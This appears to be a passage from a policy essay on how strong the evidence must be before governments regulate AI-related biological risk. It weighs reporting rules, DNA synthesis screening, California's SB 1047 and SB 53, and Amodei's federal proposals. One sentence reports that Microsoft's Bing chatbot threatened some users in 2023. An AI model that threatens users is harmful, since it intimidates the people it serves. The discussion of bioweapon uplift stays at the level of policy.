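Officials could refuse to count a catastrophe unless somebody explains how AI would make it more likely. The worked example gave no such explanation and assumed that AI increases the frequency of the largest epidemics by the same proportion as the others. In Righetti's model, by contrast, the expected toll is 14,000 deaths a year if AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and reaches about 50,000 only if AI or other tools also help to discover new dangerous viruses. Evidence that chatbots help novices in a laboratory does little to support the claim that AI or other tools would help with such discoveries.

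One drawback of the requirement is that adding detail makes a story sound more convincing but less likely to be true. Some explanations, like SecureBio's account of the simplest dangerous route, would also have to stay private.

Under a plausibility floor, officials would ignore anything below a set probability. Weitzman thought such cut-offs arbitrary and objected to treating a small, imprecise probability as zero. The worked example supports him. In its second column, AI adds about 1.2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a 100-million-death epidemic. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the official ignores that epidemic and the ban never passes. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, the official counts it and the ban passes at 15%. Nobody has a good argument for one floor over the other, yet the choice between them decides whether the ban can pass. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic has no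 number to manipulate, but applying it takes the same kind of judgement as assessing the explanation of how AI would cause the harm.

Officials should also count the harm a measure would do by holding back medical research. If a life is valued at $10 million, 1,000 extra deaths a year from delayed treatments are a loss of $10 billion a year. If the ban caused that many deaths, on top of its other costs, its threshold in the second column would double from 15% to 30%.

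Benefits can have a tail too, and Sunstein warns against precautions that eliminate the chance of a "miracle". Suppose that each year of the ban carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a discovery that would have saved 10 million lives. This adds $100 billion to the ban's yearly cost, and the ban then fails at any probability, even when the calculation includes epidemics that kill 100 million people. Both this figure and the 1-in-100 catastrophe are made up, so anyone who counts one speculative tail should have to consider the other. This makes little difference for a narrow safeguard, because most research would continue.

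Righetti thinks the risk in his scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He says tens of thousands of expected deaths a year are grave, but governments have to weigh them against other priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics. His conclusion assumes that AI's abilities stay within the limits of his scenarios. Officials who expect AI to go well beyond those limits would have a reason to do more, and should give their evidence for expecting it.

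### What waiting buys, and what it costs

Many disputes about evidence end with calls for more research that ignore what could happen in the meantime. The version of the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis that applied until 2023 told agencies to consider putting off a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that agencies often can't calculate those costs without the information they are waiting for. In his essay for SecureBio, Götting complains that people who ask for better evidence rarely count the costs of waiting for it.

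The worked example shows when research is worth waiting for. Suppose an official gives the claim a 10% chance and accepts the second column, where the threshold for a ban is 15%. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that a trial would detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no danger. A positive result would raise the official's estimate from 10% to 64%, and the ban would then be worth about $32 billion a year more than it costs. The trial has a one-in-eight chance of producing that result, so it is worth about $4 billion for each year that the decision lasts.

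A real trial would be worth much less than $4 billion, because it would measure people's success in a laboratory, not whether attacks become more likely. But a trial that cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, would pay for itself even if it were worth only a thousandth of that $4 billion, or $4 million.

The same trial has no value for the decision about the safeguard, because the official would adopt the safeguard whatever the result. A negative result would lower the official's estimate from 10% to 2.3%, which is still above the safeguard's threshold in both columns. Waiting a year for the result would cost about $250 million in expected losses without the tail and $3.2 billion with it, after subtracting the $50 million saved by waiting. It therefore makes sense to adopt the safeguard at once and run the trial to inform the decision about the ban.

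Waiting is also riskier if the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself. Weitzman thought climate change offers somewhat more chance than biotechnology to learn and correct course, because its disasters develop more slowly. Officials who wait for evidence about biological attacks may get no warning in time to do the same. They can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which result would make them act and having the rule ready.

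The cost of a delay also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision, which is why Righetti's proposal for METR did not cover models that people can download. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model adds $12 billion a year in losses, and that people would use it for five years. If a company sells access to the model and can fix the problem after one year, the expected loss is $600 million. If the developer lets people download it, the expected loss is $3 billion, because nobody can recall the copies once the trial's results are in.

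If the developer delays the download until after the trial, it can still choose whether to publish the model. But researchers have to manage without the model in the meantime, and the delay prevents little harm if people can already download something just as capable, which was Reflection's argument for releasing Beam. The case for testing before publication is therefore much stronger for the first model to reach a new level of ability than for later models at that level.

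## Which measures need strong evidence, and which do not?

The safeguard and the ban in the worked example both limited what AI companies could offer, but many real measures don't. A government can commission a study, make companies report their test results, or make DNA suppliers check their customers. Evidence that is far too weak to justify a ban may be enough to justify any of these.

### Process rules and substantive rules

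In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign an AI safety bill called SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that governments should hold "highly committal policy" to a high standard of evidence, because a major law based on a misunderstanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. A trial can measure this by comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet.

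They did not define "highly committal", but they still wanted governments to act. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They also thought models should be tested before release and reports of misuse collected afterwards. Others have used similar language to argue for waiting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

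Bommasani and 19 other scholars returned to the subject in a July 2025 article in *Science*. In Stanford HAI's interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that a shortage of good evidence doesn't paralyse governments. He suggested giving companies incentives to let outsiders test models before release, and legally protecting independent researchers who test them in good faith. He also acknowledged that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation.

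*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts from the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies calling for more research in order to delay rules. It divides regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information.

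Casper and colleagues' argument depends on who has the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from it. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. If nobody requires companies to look for risks and record what they find, officials may be waiting for evidence that companies would rather not produce.

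Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. The measures include registering the most capable models, assessing their risks, commissioning outside assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part. The United States had only one in full, which was a government AI safety institute, and partial proposals for two more.

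Both groups want testing, disclosure and incident reports, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. The distinction between process and substance is also only a rough guide to how much evidence a measure needs. Process rules usually cost less, but a rule that made every developer wait six months for an outside assessment could cost more than a substantive rule against selling a model without a biological filter. Officials still have to estimate the cost of each measure, because that cost sets its threshold probability.

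### Burden, creep and industry ties

Companies may object that 15 sets of requirements are too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments and staged releases. That is a good answer for the largest companies but a weaker one for a small developer with no compliance staff, which is one reason to limit the rules to the most capable models.

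Governments usually set that limit by the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that there was "no solid evidence" behind the figures governments had chosen. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to danger, and say that a substantive rule would need a careful cost-benefit analysis. But if a company only has to register its model, a figure set too low seems to lead only to some unnecessary paperwork for models that the rule covers by mistake. A figure set too high is more serious, because officials would hear nothing about a dangerous model that fell below it.

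Another objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens. They argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their first point is a little too confident, because an agency with staff and a budget may look for more to regulate regardless of what the information shows. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring a new vote before a reporting rule becomes a restriction.

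Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had ties to AI companies that it did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The group later added a note that some members had unlisted affiliations, without saying which, and its 2025 article does disclose such ties. Readers should have had this information from the start. But the argument for requiring strong evidence before an expensive ban rests on the ban's cost, whoever makes the argument. Commercial interests also don't always favour less regulation, since some of the loudest warnings about biological risk have come from companies that sell AI.

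### What the 2023 executive order asked for

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, officials had seen that year's demonstrations but no controlled trial. The order's biological provisions differed greatly in how much evidence they needed (Federal Register, 2023).

| Provision | Main cost if AI adds no risk | Main support in October 2023 | Was that enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
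| Studies of how AI affects biological risk | Time and money for research | Demonstrations and expert warnings | Yes |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Paperwork | The same, plus companies' unpublished findings | Yes |
| A lower reporting threshold for biological models | Paperwork for more developers | Argument | Yes, as a provisional figure |
| DNA screening as a condition of research funding | Checks by suppliers and some delay for scientists | Long-standing expert advice, independent of AI | Yes, even without AI |

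**Risk studies.** The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological and other weapons, and to recommend any rules it thought necessary. It also told the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies. To justify a study, officials need only a plausible question and a chance that the answer will affect a decision. The demonstrations easily met that standard.

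The order told the first department to evaluate what models could do, but it could also have required a comparison of people working with and without them. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, asked what method the experts would use to judge the risk with and without AI tools. A large controlled trial was the obvious answer, but nobody published one on laboratory work until 2026. The National Academies reported in 2025, after a new president had revoked the order.

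**Reporting.** Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and their safety test results. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. In 2023, senators had to rely on private briefings about Anthropic's tests. A reporting rule entitles officials to the same kind of information from every large developer.

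Suppose a reporting rule costs 20 companies $1 million a year each, and an official sees a 10% chance that AI adds $12 billion a year in losses, as claimed in the worked example. The rule is then worth its cost if it prevents about 1.7% of those losses. The number of companies and the cost are invented, but the real cost would have to be many times higher before the evidence of 2023 looked too weak to justify the rule. The reports can prevent losses only if someone is ready to act on them.

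For biological weapons, the interim rule covered the results of any tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. Such a rule can discourage testing if companies expect a bad result to cause trouble. Requiring a minimum set of tests would fix the problem, at some extra cost.

The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³, a thousand times fewer, if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. There was a reasonable argument for the lower threshold, because a specialised model can be powerful in its field without being large. But the demonstrations of 2023 mostly involved chatbots, so they could not show that models trained on biological sequences were dangerous, or at what size they would become so.

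Both figures in the order applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, which the secretary then had to update regularly. That is a sensible way to use numbers with little evidence behind them. The 10²³ threshold would have been very hard to defend in a rule that barred researchers from training or publishing such models, because many of those researchers work on medicines.

**Screening of DNA orders.** Scientists routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, the supplier checks whether it contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The executive order required the White House science office to write a screening framework, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that follow it.

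The order justified this partly on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. But the case for screening is much older. CSET noted that experts had recommended it for nearly two decades, and described the effects of AI on biological risk as "still unclear". The suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

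A measure with this kind of independent support needs less evidence about AI. If B is the loss per year that it would avert even if the claim about AI were false, its threshold probability becomes

(C − B) ÷ (L × s)

When B is larger than the cost C, the result is below zero, and the measure is worthwhile even if AI adds no risk at all. In the forecasting study behind the worked example, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% before any further advance in AI. On the same assumptions about deaths and their value, this is an expected loss of $3 billion a year. Screening that averted one-twentieth of it would be worth $150 million a year, so a screening system that cost $100 million would pass without any trial of a language model. (The last two figures are illustrative. Screening wouldn't prevent most laboratory accidents, which are part of the 0.3%.)

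Screening also shows the limits of sorting rules into process and substance. It is neither kind of rule for an AI developer, but it is partly substantive for a DNA supplier because it stops some sales. Officials could still justify it on the evidence available in 2023, because it was fairly cheap and most of the argument for it did not depend on AI.

The order's screening requirement was too narrow because it was tied to federal research money. CSET pointed out that this covers most biological research but not a lone attacker with no federal grant. Better evidence about AI would not have fixed this, because only Congress could require every supplier to screen.

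### What became of the order

The White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, on his first day back in office. No new finding about biological risk prompted the revocation, which removed the basis for the reporting rule. Casper and colleagues thought it might also permanently stall the Department of Commerce's proposed regulation to require regular reporting.

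The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about how to regulate AI, but both called for screening DNA orders. In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. The order told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quotes a passage from the order that calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives that Biden's order had used.

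But the replacement was late, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the path forward after the May order uncertain. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the order's funding requirement and penalties. It also wanted Congress to write the requirement into law so that it would not change with each administration.

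In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI, the think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories called the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

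The letter's list of signatories supports that statement. It includes Kevin Esvelt, who had filled the test tubes for the 2023 White House demonstration, and Sayash Kapoor, who together with Arvind Narayanan had argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They could both support screening without agreeing about the danger from chatbots.

Some of the signatories also had something to gain. The newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, pointed out that OpenAI announced a biodefence programme on the same day, and said AI companies were selling the antidote to their own poison. Several DNA suppliers also signed. Most large suppliers already screen, so a mandate would mainly add costs for competitors that don't. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents this as an advantage, because companies that meet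 the standard would no longer lose business to those that skip it. For the same reason, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of screening policy.

Two days before the letter, Trump signed another executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The order does not mention biology, and it states that nothing in its section on these models authorises mandatory licensing.

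A lack of evidence doesn't easily explain the omission. Voluntary early access is about as mild as a process rule can be, and by June 2026 leading models had outscored expert virologists on practical questions for more than a year. Officials may have thought other arrangements already addressed biological risk, but the order doesn't mention any. In a letter later that month, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) raised the biological risks of AI with the White House science office and quoted the company leaders' warning. In July, the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

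The replacement for the screening framework arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it as much stronger than the 2024 version. Suppliers used to vouch for their own compliance, but a federal standards agency will now verify and test their screening systems. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

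It still covers only people who receive federal money, the gap CSET had identified three years earlier. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close that gap, but neither had become law by mid-November. California legislators have proposed a similar state rule in Assembly Bill 1864. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the country needs a single standard because buyers could easily avoid laws that vary by state.

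The history of screening partly supports the worry about creep. Voluntary guidance in 2010 became a funding condition in 2024 and a condition with serious penalties in 2026, and it may become law for everyone. But these changes took 16 years, and many of the companies that would have to comply with the law asked for it.

### Why California rejected one bill and passed another

By contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping to cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence"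 of such harm from advanced models. In vetoing it, Newsom wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

In the same message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These two positions are compatible only if something short of a catastrophe can count as evidence, and he didn't say in the message what would. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, made a related criticism of the bill's opponents. It conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur build a biological weapon, but argued that regulation was meant to ensure that nobody ever did.

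A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The law does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

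The evidence had become somewhat stronger in the meantime. Models had overtaken virologists on a difficult test, and two companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. But there had been no AI-enabled attack, and the results of the Active Site trial were not yet available. The measure had changed more than the evidence. A state that thought the evidence too weak for SB 1047 could consistently accept a law that mainly produced more evidence. Newsom had also asked experts for advice after the veto, and their report recommended transparency. Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 statement with Bommasani, was one of the group's three leaders.

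People disagreed about how to classify SB 1047. Transformer described it as a law that made companies write and keep their own commitments without dictating their content, which sounds like a process rule. Critics focused on the bill's ban and liability provisions. Because the bill combined safety plans with the ban, lawmakers had to judge both by a single standard of evidence. Separate bills would have let them accept the plans while they argued about the ban.

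New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also centres on published safety plans, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, which could include these. If Congress overrides the reporting rules without an equivalent replacement, officials will have less evidence for later decisions.

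The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these requirements are procedural, but the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act therefore gives officials a substantive power before anyone knows whether they will need it. How much proof they should have before using it is a separate question, just as a legislature can let judges issue search warrants and still require evidence for each one.

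### Deciding in advance what would count

Governments can also write the evidence standard into the rule. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches possible discoveries, such as a specific model ability or harm, with policy responses. People may agree on a response in advance even if they disagree about whether it will be needed.

Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky and others had developed for AI companies, which require certain protections once a model has a certain ability. In Karnofsky's biological example, that ability is replacing an expert adviser on making weapons. A company could release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to store it so that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Until a model has that ability, the company only has to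 write a plan and keep testing.

Transformer argued that governments should make companies write such commitments and keep them, but that it was too early to put specific triggers into law, because nobody knew well enough which abilities to look for or how to test for them. It also warned against waiting until a trigger was met to start legislating, since a law might take another two years.

Companies can change triggers that they set themselves, as Anthropic did in its planning trials. Setting triggers in law could prevent that, but a law written around an older virology test would now apply to every leading model. A legal trigger therefore needs a procedure, preferably one outside the companies' control, for replacing a test that is no longer informative.

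The wording of a trigger can matter as much as the ability it describes. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the uplift ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Consider two possible rules:

- **Act if a trial shows that AI helps.** The Active Site result would not set off this rule, because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect.
- **Act unless a trial shows that AI less than doubles success.** The same result would set off this rule, because the interval extends above 2.

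The first rule suits a costly ban, and the second suits a cheap safeguard. With a trial of that size, the first rule would miss a true doubling of success about 60% of the time. A small or careless trial would nearly always trigger the second rule, even if there were no real effect, because small trials have wide confidence intervals. But this gives companies that want to avoid the safeguard a reason to pay for a large trial.

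A trigger also has to work if nobody runs the study. Under the first rule, a company can avoid regulation by not funding trials. A government can prevent this by paying for the trial itself, or by setting a date on which the safeguard becomes mandatory unless someone has produced the evidence.

Some rules take effect before the evidence is complete and include an expiry date or a review clause. An expiry date ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it, so supporters have to make their case again, whereas a review clause keeps the rule in force while officials look at it, so opponents have to make the case for change. This difference matters most when the new evidence is inconclusive, as it often has been. An expiry date therefore better suits an expensive restriction that lawmakers adopted on weak evidence, while a review clause is enough for a cheap reporting rule.

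Expiry and review dates should match the pace of research. A restriction that expired after 12 months would probably lapse before a trial like Active Site's produced results. The new DNA screening policy calls for a review at least every four years. That is reasonable for a measure whose value doesn't depend on the latest model, although NTI wants Congress to require a review of any binding screening rules every two years. Four years would be far too long between reviews of a rule based on what chatbots can do, since the models in RAND's planning study are barely more than three years older than today's.

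Expiry dates work badly for rules about downloadable models, because renewing a lapsed rule does nothing about models that developers published in the meantime. A safer design would keep the restriction in place during a funded study and lift it automatically if the results meet a limit that officials set beforehand.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a plan for federal legislation on the dangers of advanced AI in general. The parts of the plan would need very different amounts of evidence. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. Bommasani's group and Casper's have both supported similar process rules. Several companies already accept versions of them, so the evidence about biological risk is more than strong enough to justify these rules.

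Amodei would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they used a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay could be very expensive in such a competitive industry, so the measure needs better evidence than a reporting rule does, even though it formally affects only how developers work. The evidence would have to come mainly from research on AI systems that improve AI, since laboratory trials with novices provide little evidence about that.

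The most demanding part of the plan would let the government block risky training. Congress could reasonably create this power on current evidence, as the EU did with its power to withdraw models, if each use had to meet a high standard. Officials would have to decide before there was a model to test, so they would rely on forecasts and on results from earlier models. Both have been poor guides to how much AI helps people in a laboratory. A general pause, which Amodei opposes, would need even stronger evidence because it would stop work on models whether or not they were dangerous.

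David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Lawmakers could test it by checking who would bear the costs. Rules that applied only to the few companies with the most capable models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the rules also covered small developers whose models are well behind the leaders.
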